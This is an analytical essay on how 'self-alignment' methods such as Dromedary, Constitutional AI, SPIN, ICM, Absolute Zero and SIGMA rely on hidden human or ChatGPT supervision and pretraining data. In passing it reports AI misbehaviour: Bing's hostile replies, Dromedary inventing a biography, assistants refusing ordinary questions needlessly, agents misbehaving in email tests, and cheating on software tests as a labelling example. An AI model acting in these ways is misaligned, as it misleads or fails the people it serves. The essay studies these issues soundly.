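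Sometimes the model learned an exemplar's phrasing without learning when to use it. The exemplar about alpacas introduces a Wikipedia passage with "here is what I know about". When the researchers asked the final Dromedary about the weather in New York, it used this opening and recited facts about the city's population, although the weather exemplar demonstrates a suitable answer. They also asked who Zhiqing Sun is, a question taken word for word from another exemplar. That exemplar responds by asking for more context, but Dromedary again began "Here is what I know about" and invented a biography.

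The researchers chose all these samples, so the samples do not show how common each pattern was among the 258,878 answers in the first training set. Swapping the exemplars and retraining the model is a better way to measure their influence.

### The work behind a short rule

Finding out which rules an assistant needs is harder than copying them, and Microsoft had years of experience to draw on. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, quotes the company as saying that it began testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020 and that the results helped to inform the new Bing. The article's title comes from a reply that a user in India reported in November 2022, though *Fortune* could not authenticate it. After the new Bing made similar remarks to a *New York Times* columnist, Microsoft's chief technology officer said that such things would be "impossible to discover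 in the lab". Roulston told reporters that the company was adjusting the rules "as more users interact with our technology".

None of this proves that the five sentences in Dromedary's prompt came from testing. Most of them are generic enough to have been written in a first draft. They also weren't enough to make an assistant behave well, because Bing Chat became notorious for hostile replies while its prompt included an instruction to be positive and engaging.

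*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives a clearer example of a lesson that was learned by collecting human preferences and that others could then reuse. Bai and colleagues explain that Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions because the paid workers who compared its answers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues therefore set out to build an assistant that engages with such requests and explains its objections. Dromedary's prompt for longer answers describes the same behaviour, including "elucidating the reasoning behind my stance". Sun and colleagues don't say that they took this idea from Anthropic, and they could have thought of it themselves, but Anthropic had already published both the problem and its remedy.

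Bai and colleagues chose their principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", which suggests that they made repeated attempts and read some of the results. The Dromedary paper doesn't report how many drafts the team wrote or how many hours they spent. It mentions, though, that they kept the name "Watson" in the prompt because it uses fewer tokens than "Dromedary", so they paid attention to small details.

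In their paper on Dromedary-2, Sun and colleagues describe more of the judgement involved. For reinforcement learning, they added principles describing how they would expect a well-aligned assistant to behave. The reward model normally received three principles at random for each request, but the team made the one on ethics more likely for requests meant to provoke harmful answers, and the one on consistent reasoning more likely for reasoning problems. In a side experiment, they wrote principles to prevent the needless refusals seen in assistants such as LLaMA-2-Chat, so they had learned from Meta's model which fault to correct. They call writing principles "intricate" because nobody can foresee every situation and principles may conflict. They recommend involving ethicists and other stakeholders. Researchers were still borrowing principles in 2026, when Zhang and colleagues drew on Anthropic's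 constitution for SIGMA.

### How much the borrowing matters

Sun and colleagues write in a footnote that their principles involve so few bits of information that "a thorough examination of these bits is warranted". A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The remark closely follows a footnote by Bai and colleagues, who argue that nobody can grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels, whereas a short list of principles makes the aims of training easy to see. Sun and colleagues published Dromedary's principles in full, so anyone can compare them with Microsoft's.

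A choice that takes few bits to specify can still depend on a lot of earlier work. Choosing one of $N$ equally likely styles takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024 styles, but somebody still had to develop the chosen style. The exemplars contain far more than ten bits, and they also depend on earlier work. OpenAI and its contractors had already worked out how a chatbot might talk about its limits and lay out an answer, so the Dromedary team could reproduce the result in a few paragraphs.

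Some evidence suggests that the exact wording of principles matters little. Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes training with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised from it and stopped expressing a desire for power, for example, although longer lists gave finer control over particular harms. If one vague sentence can have this effect, Dromedary might have turned out much the same with 16 principles that drew nothing from Bing. However, Constitutional AI starts with a model that human feedback has already made helpful, so this result may not apply to a base model such as LLaMA.

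The principles borrowed from Bing Chat's prompt only modestly weaken the claim that Dromedary was built from scratch. Bing Chat wrote none of Dromedary's training answers, so the borrowing is not distillation, and a team with no access to existing assistants could also have come up with a rule about rigorous reasoning. The exemplars weaken the claim more, because ChatGPT's phrasing is plainly visible in the finished model's answers. A team that had never seen ChatGPT would have had to decide for itself how an assistant should refuse, admit ignorance and organise a reply, and would probably have needed several attempts.

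The most direct test of the principles would be an *ablation*, which means removing them one at a time and retraining the model. The Dromedary paper leaves this to future work. Principles 5 and 15, two of the three that the model often cited for general requests, came from Bing Chat. But a citation does not show that the principle changed the answer, and LLaMA could presumably have written a poem without principle 15, for example.

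## How other low-annotation methods compare

Like Dromedary, many methods that claim to need little human annotation depend on supervision that their headline counts omit, either from earlier human labels or from ChatGPT. Some rely on these sources much more heavily than Dromedary does, and a few use neither. The eight methods compared here were published between 2022 and 2026 and cover this range.

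Five of these methods date from the field's early history. *Self-Instruct* (2022) used 175 seed tasks, which Dromedary reused, to have the base model GPT-3 write its own training set. In Constitutional AI, from the same month, a model criticises, revises and compares answers according to written principles. In instruction backtranslation, which researchers at Meta published in 2023, the model reads a passage of web text and writes a request that the passage would answer. Self-rewarding language models, which came from Meta in 2024, grade their own answers and train on the grades. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposed SPIN, which trains a model to prefer the answers in an existing dataset to the ones it writes itself.

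The recent papers make bolder claims. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), in which a base model labels a dataset by searching for the labels that fit together best. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming puzzles that it set for itself. The newest method, SIGMA (2026), improves a model's safety from a written specification.

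| Method and starting model | Headline claim | Source of requests | Source of first answers | Source of preferences | Proprietary models used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct: base GPT-3 | 175 seed tasks | Its creators (175), then the model | Its creators (175), then the model | None | GPT-3, as the model in training |
| Constitutional AI: Anthropic base model, helped by an assistant already trained to be helpful | Principles are the "only human oversight" | People (177,792) and models (1,105,777) | The helpful assistant | People for helpfulness (135,296), a model for harmlessness (182,831) | Anthropic's own |
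| Instruction backtranslation: base LLaMA | 3,200 seed examples | OpenAssistant volunteers, then the model | OpenAssistant volunteers, then writers of web pages | None, but the model filters its training pairs | None |
| Self-rewarding models: base Llama 2 | The model provides its own rewards | OpenAssistant volunteers, then Llama-2-Chat | OpenAssistant volunteers, then the model | The model, after learning from volunteers' rankings | None |
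| SPIN: Zephyr, already tuned as an assistant | No additional human-annotated data | ChatGPT, playing a user | ChatGPT | None, but dataset answers count as better than the model's | ChatGPT |
| ICM: base Llama 3.1 and base Claude 4 Sonnet | No external supervision | Public test sets, Anthropic's production data | Mostly the same collections | The base model | Claude, as the model in training |
| Absolute Zero: base Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 | "Zero data" | The model | The model | None, because Python checks the answers | None |
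| SIGMA: Qwen 3.6-27B, already tuned as an assistant | Only a Model Spec and high-level prompts | The model | The model | The model | None added by SIGMA |

The dependence on outside supervision takes three forms:

- Constitutional AI, instruction backtranslation, self-rewarding models and ICM reuse data that people produced for earlier projects. So do both Dromedary models.
- SPIN, as its creators tested it, learned from a proprietary teacher.
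- Self-Instruct and Absolute Zero used neither after pretraining, although the Self-Instruct team wrote new tasks of its own.

SIGMA is harder to classify because, although it adds no human answers or teacher model, it starts from an already trained assistant and inherits whatever supervision that assistant had.

Outside sources of requests have been harder to eliminate than outside sources of preferences. Six of the eight methods take at least their first requests from people or ChatGPT. The other two, Absolute Zero and SIGMA, have the model generate all of them. This works for Absolute Zero because a computer can check the answers, and for SIGMA because its starting model can already generate text that resembles requests to an assistant.

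### Human data from earlier projects

Constitutional AI used the most human preference data of the eight. Bai and colleagues began with an assistant that Anthropic had trained on human comparisons to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 prompts to try to draw harmful replies from a model, and a base model generated another 140,335 by imitating them. The helpful assistant answered each prompt, then criticised and revised its answer four times, each time following one of 16 principles chosen at random. Bai and colleagues trained a base model on these revisions and, to keep it useful, on the helpful assistant's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests, all written by people.

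To train the reward model for the reinforcement learning stage, the team used a language model, guided by the principles, to choose the less harmful answer in 182,831 pairs. For helpfulness, they used 135,296 human comparisons. These human comparisons made up 43% of the total and outnumbered the 77,000 annotations that the Dromedary paper attributes to InstructGPT.

The human comparisons of helpfulness also influenced the harmlessness training, because the assistant that wrote and revised the answers had been trained on them. The harmlessness judge was more independent in the main version, where the labels came from a base model given the principles and a few worked examples, not from an aligned assistant. In another version, where the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, Bai and colleagues used the helpful assistant because it reasoned better.

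Instruction backtranslation and self-rewarding models both began with 3,200 requests and answers from OpenAssistant, the volunteer project that also supplied some of Dromedary-2's requests. In backtranslation, the remaining answers are passages from the web, so people wrote nearly all the text that the model learned to produce. Most of that text is not hidden supervision, but the 3,200 examples show how an assistant should respond, and a model trained on them selected the web passages to use as answers.

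The self-rewarding method also depends on people for its grading, which the model learned from the volunteers' rankings of one another's answers. Most of the requests it later answered came from Meta's conventionally trained Llama-2-Chat. This dependence is weaker, but it means the model was not working only from its own output.

Many projects can also reuse the same small set of human-written texts. *REFINE-AF* (2025), which adds reinforcement learning with automated feedback to this kind of self-generated data, starts from the same 175 seeds as Self-Instruct. Alpaca and Dromedary used them too. The Self-Instruct team wrote the seeds, 25 classification tasks and 150 others, choosing what they considered diverse and interesting uses of a language model. They intended the seeds to show correct solutions as well as encourage variety.

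The seeds' wording is not especially close to that of the team's test requests. For the test requests modelled on real users' needs, the average similarity between a seed and its nearest match was 0.34, where identical texts score 1. The seeds therefore probably matter more for the kinds of task they suggest than for their particular content. Through those kinds of task, one team's idea of what a language model is for has influenced at least four projects over three years.

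### SPIN's teacher was ChatGPT

Chen and colleagues describe SPIN as a game between two versions of a model. The older version answers requests from a dataset, and the newer version learns to tell these answers from "human" ones. Their experiments used 50,000 requests from UltraChat200k, a filtered subset of UltraChat. The starting model was Zephyr, a version of the base model Mistral-7B already fine-tuned on the full UltraChat200k dataset.

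Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, created UltraChat by having two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one as the user and the other as the assistant. ChatGPT also proposed many of the topics and opening questions, starting from 30 broad subjects. The copy playing the user tended to act like the assistant, so Ding and colleagues gave it prompts describing various user personalities. They also deleted messages that thanked the assistant too politely, to make the dialogue more realistic. The human material was mainly 10,000 passages of web text and a list of common Wikipedia subjects.

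SPIN's own mathematics shows why the origin of the data matters. Let $p_t$ be the older version of the model, $y$ the dataset's answer to a request $x$, and $y'$ the older version's answer. The newer version $p$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}).$$

The loss falls when the dataset's answer becomes more likely and the model's earlier answer becomes less likely. The number $\lambda$ controls how far the model moves in each round. Under idealised conditions, Chen and colleagues prove that the next version satisfies

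$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

If $\lambda=1$, the two copies of $p_t$ cancel and the model matches the dataset in a single round. With a larger $\lambda$, the model moves towards the dataset gradually and stops only when its distribution matches the dataset's. Chen and colleagues note that a fixed set of human answers limits how well the model can perform. In their experiments the answers came from ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's performance was the limit and the training was a form of distillation.

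An example from the paper shows the model picking up ChatGPT's style. Before SPIN training, Zephyr invented exact percentages when asked how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer begins "I don't have access to current data" and continues with "However". After one round of SPIN, the model also said it did not have access to the latest statistics, then continued with "However". Dromedary learned the same pattern from its exemplars, while this model learned it directly from ChatGPT's answers.

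Chen and colleagues still show that SPIN gets more out of a dataset than ordinary training does. SPIN raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, while further ordinary training on the full dataset added less than one percent. SPIN would presumably work with answers from people too. The experiments are weaker evidence that a model can improve without a stronger one. SPIN matched or outperformed a version of Zephyr trained on about 62,000 preferences from GPT-4. Both models had learned from ChatGPT's answers, so the comparison shows only that SPIN could do without GPT-4's additional judgements.

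The "self" in a method's name can also refer to the procedure rather than the model being trained. *SeDi-Instruct* (self-directed instruction generation, 2025) trains the base model Llama-3-8B on data from other models. One version generates the data with ChatGPT. The other uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is openly available but had already been trained as an assistant, so even this version depends on earlier alignment work.

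### What SIGMA inherits

SIGMA uses no separate teacher model. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen 3.6-27B a list of 12 subject areas, such as medicine and national security, and three sources of danger: a malicious user, a malicious document or other outside material, and a misaligned model. From these, Qwen wrote 935 scenarios and then 7,137 pairs of tasks. The tasks in a pair differ in one fact that changes the right response, such as whether someone has authorised an action. Qwen also wrote the grading criteria, checked them against the spec and rejected tasks it found too easy. In the supervised version of training, it wrote 16 answers to each task with the spec in view and was then trained on the best one.

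Much of this work requires the model to recognise a dilemma, write grading criteria and judge whether an answer follows a policy, abilities that assistant training provides. Zhang and colleagues state that they assume a model with such training and with reasoning ability.

A pilot experiment for one of the comparison methods also suggests that Qwen could already follow the spec. Qwen answered a sample of simpler safety prompts with the spec in view, and every answer passed the check against the spec. Qwen judged its own answers, so the check may have been lenient. SIGMA seems largely to have taught Qwen to do reliably without the spec what it could often already do with the spec in view.

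Despite its inherited supervision, SIGMA shows that a finished assistant can produce useful safety data for itself. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen on 1,900 safety examples made with help from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. In the email-agent tests, that model misbehaved in 27.2% of cases, compared with 3.8% for the SIGMA model. The SIGMA model had several times as many examples, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison doesn't show whether a base model could do the same, and how much SIGMA relies on human labels or proprietary models ultimately depends on how Qwen's developers trained it.

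### Methods that use neither after pretraining

The clearest cases of independence are in programming, where people have already published plenty of suitable material and a computer can test answers. *SelfCodeAlign* (2024) starts with Python functions from a public code collection. A base model lists the concepts in each function, then uses them to create a new task of a chosen difficulty. The human guidance consists of the code, its documentation and 21 worked examples. None of this is assistant data, and the method uses no stronger model.

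Absolute Zero goes further because it needs no collection of code. Each of its puzzles involves a program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o=p(i)$. If the program doubles a number, the model may have to predict the output for the input 3, find an input that gives 6, or write the program from several input-output pairs. Running the program shows whether the answer is right.

The same model sets the puzzles and earns a reward for choosing a suitable difficulty. The reward is $1-\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, or zero when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A puzzle that the model solves once in four attempts therefore earns 0.75. Zhao and colleagues supplied one initial example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but say the model could have started without it.

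This training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose only from 16.0 to 19.2, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on what the base model has already learned. Wen and colleagues caution that Qwen models' benchmark scores can rise even when training rewards are random, which they attribute to test material in the models' training data. The smaller gain for Llama is therefore easier to interpret.

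"Zero data" fairly describes what Absolute Zero adds after pretraining, but the method does not teach a model to behave as an assistant. No program can check whether a refusal is tactful or whether advice suits the person asking. Zhao and colleagues also found that the Llama version occasionally produced worrying reasoning, and call for training that accounts for safety.

ICM is an attempt to extend unsupervised training to helpfulness and harmlessness, using the base model's own grasp of these concepts. For a dataset $D$ of items $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it looks for labels that give a high value of

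$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i))-I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the base model can predict each label from all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The search begins with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds and corrects labels one at a time.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements about what is more harmless. One pair compares lying with honesty, and the other compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code. Each pair contains a claim and its reverse, so there are four ways to label the statements without contradiction. A model given "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true will predict that correct code is more harmless than cheating. This favours labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless,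 or lying and cheating as more harmless, over mixing the two. The labelling that favours lying and cheating doesn't fit the meaning of "harmless" that the model learned in pretraining. Human usage of the word therefore determines the labels, even though no person assigns them.

ICM's results are the best evidence among these methods that a base model can replace human preference labels. Wen and colleagues trained models to choose the more helpful and harmless of two answers, then measured how often the models agreed with the majority of four people. Training on ICM's labels gave 68.0% agreement, compared with 65.5% for labels from individual people and 65.2% for labels from GPT-4o. The team also used the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of answers, and trained a reward model for an assistant on those labels. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained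 with Anthropic's production-quality human labels.

ICM removes the labels but still reuses earlier human work, because the requests and pairs of answers it labels came from public test sets and Anthropic's production data. It also can't convey a preference that the base model does not already associate with the task. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems in which the "better" one always mentioned the sun. When told only to judge which poem was better, the model did no better than chance. A developer with an unusual policy on refusals would face the same difficulty and would have to write the policy down.

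*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the search for coherent labels in such methods as unsupervised, but the full training process as "semi-supervised", because the pretrained model determines which labels look coherent. The same reasoning applies, less formally, to Self-Instruct and Absolute Zero. A method that adds no human answers and no teacher after pretraining depends more on what the model learned during pretraining.

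### Where the papers disclose their inputs

The SPIN abstract accurately states that the method starts from a fine-tuned model, but it misleadingly calls the training data "human-annotated". Chen and colleagues correct this in one sentence of their experimental setup, where they write that OpenAI's models produced the dialogues. Ding and colleagues had already written in the UltraChat abstract that their data involved no human queries.

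The Constitutional AI abstract correctly states that no human labels identified harmful outputs. It then calls the principles the "only human oversight", which is true for harmlessness but not for the whole assistant. Bai and colleagues explain in their introduction that people provided the helpfulness labels, and they call the reward model a "hybrid".

The SIGMA paper mentions the starting model's assistant training and the source of the spec in its main text but not in its abstract. Zhang and colleagues adapted the list of subject areas from another 2026 paper on training beneficial models, as they note in an appendix.

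Wen and colleagues make clear in their abstract that ICM starts from pretrained models, and they say in the main text that people would still have to write any principles and check that the model interprets them as intended. Their appendix includes a result less favourable to ICM than the abstract's comparison of the two finished assistants. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average in direct tests than the one trained on ICM's labels, though ICM was slightly ahead for the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku.

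Instruction backtranslation has the most informative abstract of the group because it mentions both the seed data and the web text. For the other methods, the most important dependence appears in the main text, usually where the experiments begin, and the appendices mostly add detail.

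## What base models had already read

If a base model's pretraining text included ChatGPT's answers, a team could avoid proprietary models at every later step and still benefit from their outputs.

Developers may expose a base model to assistant-like text by accident, when they scrape chatbot answers from the web, or deliberately, when they add *instruction data* (requests paired with suitable answers). They may also use an existing assistant to write or select part of the pretraining text.

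### Chatbot answers scraped by accident

The most explicit admission comes from DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, media reports in January 2025 said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on OpenAI models' outputs. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a peer-reviewed paper published in *Nature* that September, states that DeepSeek trained R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. It also states that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly.

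DeepSeek gives no figure for these answers and has not published the training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which grades developers on openness, gave the company no credit for its account of how it acquired data, partly because the account doesn't separate DeepSeek's own crawling from existing public datasets. DeepSeek-V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so if even one token in a thousand came from OpenAI's models, that would be 14.8 billion tokens, vastly more than contractors wrote for InstructGPT.

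A small share could also have a large effect on self-alignment. In an idealised picture, a base model treats each document as coming from some kind of source $k$, such as a forum, a newspaper or a chatbot. With $C$ for the principles and exemplars, its distribution over answers is then a mixture:

$$p_0(y\mid C,x)=\sum_k p_0(k\mid C,x)\;p_0(y\mid k,C,x).$$

If chatbots wrote 1% of the training text, the model would seldom write like a chatbot without being prompted to. Examples in the prompt written in a chatbot's style can make the model almost certain to write like one, whatever share of the corpus chatbots wrote, as long as it has seen enough chatbot text to learn how a chatbot answers.

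Scraped answers may also have helped with reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by rewarding the base model for correct solutions without showing it worked examples. This works only if the base model sometimes solves a problem unaided, and Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* suggests that text from other companies' models may be one reason it could. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that other laboratories' replications show DeepSeek probably didn't need to copy OpenAI's reasoning examples. That is a good answer to the original accusation, but it doesn't settle whether scraped answers in the pretraining data helped, because the replications presumably started from base models that had also trained on recent web text.

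Models that call themselves ChatGPT are weaker evidence. TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* (2024) reported that DeepSeek-V3 did this. In the article, the AI researcher Mike Cook said the cause could be accidental, though some developers do train directly on rivals' outputs. DeepSeek-V3 had been through assistant training, so it could have picked up the name then. A model could also learn the name from news articles, since after 2022 "ChatGPT" was the most likely answer to a question about which chatbot was speaking.

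DeepSeek has since started to filter out some machine-written text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes removing mass-produced and templated web pages to reduce the risk that a model gets worse from training on other models' text. For a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes removing model-generated text that adds little information, including the outputs of "less capable models". DeepSeek regards such text as a hidden form of duplication. The filter is meant to improve quality, not to make the model independent of other assistants, and an informative answer from a strong chatbot would presumably pass it.

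### How much of the web is AI-generated

The best measurement covers Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls made between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran automatic detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' known errors. The share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text was near zero before 2022 and reached about 24% by August 2026. Among English-only pages, it was 32.8%.

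The growth has also sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then. These rates imply a share of roughly 11% in January 2025 and 2% in February 2023. The date when a model's web text was collected therefore matters more than the model's release date. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, describes a model whose web text in five European languages comes from crawls that ended in April 2024.

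These figures are only a rough guide to hidden supervision. They include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, and a model can learn little about how an assistant should handle a request from an AI-written advertisement for a roofing company. Visokay and colleagues also found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, but on 11.6% from the most prominent sites and about 6% from American universities and government bodies. A developer who favours reputable sources may therefore collect less AI text than the average suggests. The near-zero figure for the early years is partly an assumption, because the team used crawls from before 2022 to estimate the detectors' false-positive rate.

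A simpler test points to the same dates. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* describes a large public dataset built from Common Crawl. To help explain why recent crawls made better training data, Hugging Face counted seven expressions that ChatGPT often uses, including "as a large language model", "rich tapestry" and "delve". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until a crawl from spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. People use these expressions too, so the count is better evidence of when chatbot text arrived than of how much there is. It also can't distinguish a pasted ChatGPT conversation, which shows both the request and the reply, from an article that ChatGPT helped to write.

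Text from question-and-answer sites would be especially informative because it pairs requests with replies. Estimates of the AI-written share on such sites vary widely. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) cites one study that attributed about 40% of news contributions on Medium and Quora to AI, and reports about 2.5% for Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024.

Few experiments have tested how this text affects a model. Anand (2023), in *Studying the impacts of pre-training using ChatGPT generated text on downstream tasks*, pretrained one small model on news articles by journalists and another on ChatGPT's versions of them. The two did about equally well at judging sentiment, recognising names and finding answers in a passage. But neither model could hold a conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether ChatGPT's text teaches a model to talk like an assistant.

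### Instruction data added on purpose

Some developers deliberately include instruction data in pretraining. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Qwen2 Technical Report* that they added "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to the pretraining of Alibaba's Qwen2, as they had for earlier Qwen models, to improve its ability to follow instructions. They don't give the amount or origin of these data. The same report describes the later assistant training as alignment "with minimal human annotation". Both statements can be true, because the second covers only the training that took place after the base model had already been trained on instruction data.

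By 2025, developers were reporting the practice in more detail. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the full recipe for an open model from Ai2. Ai2 added the instruction data during *midtraining*, a late stage of pretraining in which the model trains on 100 billion tokens of selected text. About 1.1 billion of these tokens come from the data Ai2 had used to turn an earlier base model into the assistant Tülu 3. That is about 1.45 million documents, more than a hundred times the number of requests for which OpenAI's contractors wrote answers for InstructGPT. Another 5 billion tokens are academic tasks reworded as instructions, and about 8.3 billion are "thinking traces", in which a model reasons its way to an answer.

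Ai2 said it included instruction data and thinking traces in midtraining to "prime models for instruction-tuning". The team ran midtraining with and without this data, keeping the total amount of text the same, and the version with it scored higher on every measure used for base models. Developers therefore have a reason to add such data even if they don't plan to build an assistant.

Assistant training normally uses special symbols to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When Ai2 left these symbols in the midtraining data, the model printed them in its answers, and its score on a test of school mathematics dropped from 49.43 to 0. Ai2 then separated the turns with blank lines instead. The resulting model looks like an ordinary base model because it doesn't produce chat symbols unprompted, but it has trained on a great many conversations.

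OpenAI's proprietary models also contributed. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote some of the thinking traces, and GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. This is distillation, but it happens before the stage at which most papers start counting supervision. It also affects Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which Ai2 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also lists synthetic data in the style of assistant training among its 15 categories of pretraining text, with separate groups for general requests, science and code. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds synthetic material on factual recall, multiple-choice questions and "moral scenarios". A section of a standard multiple-choice test is also called "moral scenarios", so that material may be practice for the test rather than training in good conduct.

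NVIDIA publishes many of these datasets, and other developers reuse them. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists NVIDIA's general, mathematical and code instruction data in the final phase of pretraining, along with a small set for following instructions in chat. Any team that applies self-alignment to that base model would start with a model already trained on this data, even if the team added no annotations of its own.

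### Text that assistants write or select

Alibaba has also used its assistants to write pretraining text. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says that the assistant Qwen2-72B-Instruct and a mathematical counterpart generated pretraining data for Qwen2.5, mainly in mathematics, code and general knowledge. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Qwen2.5 models generated "trillions of text tokens" for Qwen3, including textbooks, questions with answers, and instructions.

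Absolute Zero achieved its best "zero data" results with Qwen2.5 models. Yet Yang and colleagues report that people ranked answers to help train the Qwen2 assistants, and one of those assistants wrote some of Qwen2.5's pretraining text. Human rankings therefore indirectly influenced a method described as using no data. The influence is probably weak, because mathematical solutions reveal little about what people prefer in a conversation. It would matter more for a method that aimed to teach helpfulness or tact.

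An assistant can also influence a base model without writing any of its text. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Hugging Face had the assistant Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate about 500,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. The team trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, applied it to the whole dataset and discarded every page that scored below 3, which removed 92% of the text. Meta similarly used Llama 2 to help build the classifiers that picked out good text for Llama 3. This kind of selection favours clear explanations, which may make a base model somewhat better at explaining things. It carries much less information about an assistant's behaviour than instruction data do, because the ratings are of web pages, not replies to users.

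### Which methods the objection affects

The objection about ChatGPT's outputs barely applies to the two Dromedary models. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, after LLaMA's web crawls and copies of Wikipedia were collected. The crawls matter most because refined Common Crawl text made up over 80% of the training data, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). For LLaMA-2, Meta's model card gives September 2022 as the cutoff for pretraining data. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a large Common Crawl collection from before 2023 probably contains only a small amount of AI-generated text.

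The dates don't exclude every kind of assistant text. OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in its API in January 2022, after more than a year of beta testing, so a few of their answers could have reached the web in time to be included in LLaMA-2's training data. Collections of academic tasks reworded as instructions also existed by then. Meta's list of sources for LLaMA includes none of these collections, but its description of LLaMA-2's data is too general to rule them out.

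The other methods in the comparison depend on base models of very different ages.

| Method | Base model | Could its pretraining text contain ChatGPT's outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | No, the model dates from 2020 |
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic's own | Almost certainly not, since the paper appeared in December 2022 |
| Dromedary, instruction backtranslation | LLaMA | No |
| Dromedary-2, self-rewarding models | LLaMA-2 | No, by Meta's stated cutoff |
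| SPIN | Mistral-7B | Possibly, as the model came out in September 2023 and its developers didn't disclose the data |
| ICM | Llama 3.1, Claude 4 Sonnet | Very likely |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | Very likely, and an earlier assistant wrote some of Qwen2.5's text |
| SIGMA | Qwen 3.6-27B | Very likely |

This makes it hard to tell whether alignment from scratch is possible. ICM takes its labels from base models alone, but their pretraining data probably included assistants' answers and people's opinions of them. When such a model labels one answer as more helpful than another, it may be drawing on the general use of the word "helpful" or on expectations people formed from chatbots. Dromedary's base model doesn't have this problem, but its exemplars imitate ChatGPT. A cleaner test would combine a base model from before ChatGPT with exemplars written by people who had never used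 a chatbot, though such exemplars are now hard to get.

### Human text that already answers questions

LLaMA had no ChatGPT conversations to learn from, but it had plenty of examples of people helping one another. Forums, manuals, advice columns and lists of frequently asked questions all show how to respond to a request. Suppose a forum page consists of a question $x$ followed by an answer $y$. The pretraining loss on that page splits into two parts:

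$$-\log p(x,y)=-\log p(x)-\log p(y\mid x).$$

Supervised fine-tuning minimises this same second part when a contractor writes the answer. Pretraining on such a page therefore trains the model in the same way as the first stage of InstructGPT, except that an unpaid writer, not a contractor, wrote the answer.

Some of the text even records people's preferences. Meta's LLaMA paper reports that the training data included the 28 largest sites of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, with the answers to each question sorted by users' votes, highest first. The most popular answer therefore comes straight after the question, and a model trained on these pages can learn to produce that kind of answer first.

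Most authors leave all this out of their counts, for good reasons. Nobody wrote the forum posts to train an assistant, so they cost the project nothing extra. They also fall outside the usual definition of supervised fine-tuning, which DeepSeek's supplement, for example, describes as training on "a curated dataset of input-output pairs". A web crawl mixes good answers with insults, spam and half-finished arguments. And if two methods start from the same base model, its pretraining text can't explain why one does better than the other. Dromedary-2 and LLaMA-2-Chat both started from LLaMA-2, so comparing their annotation counts is still fair in this respect.
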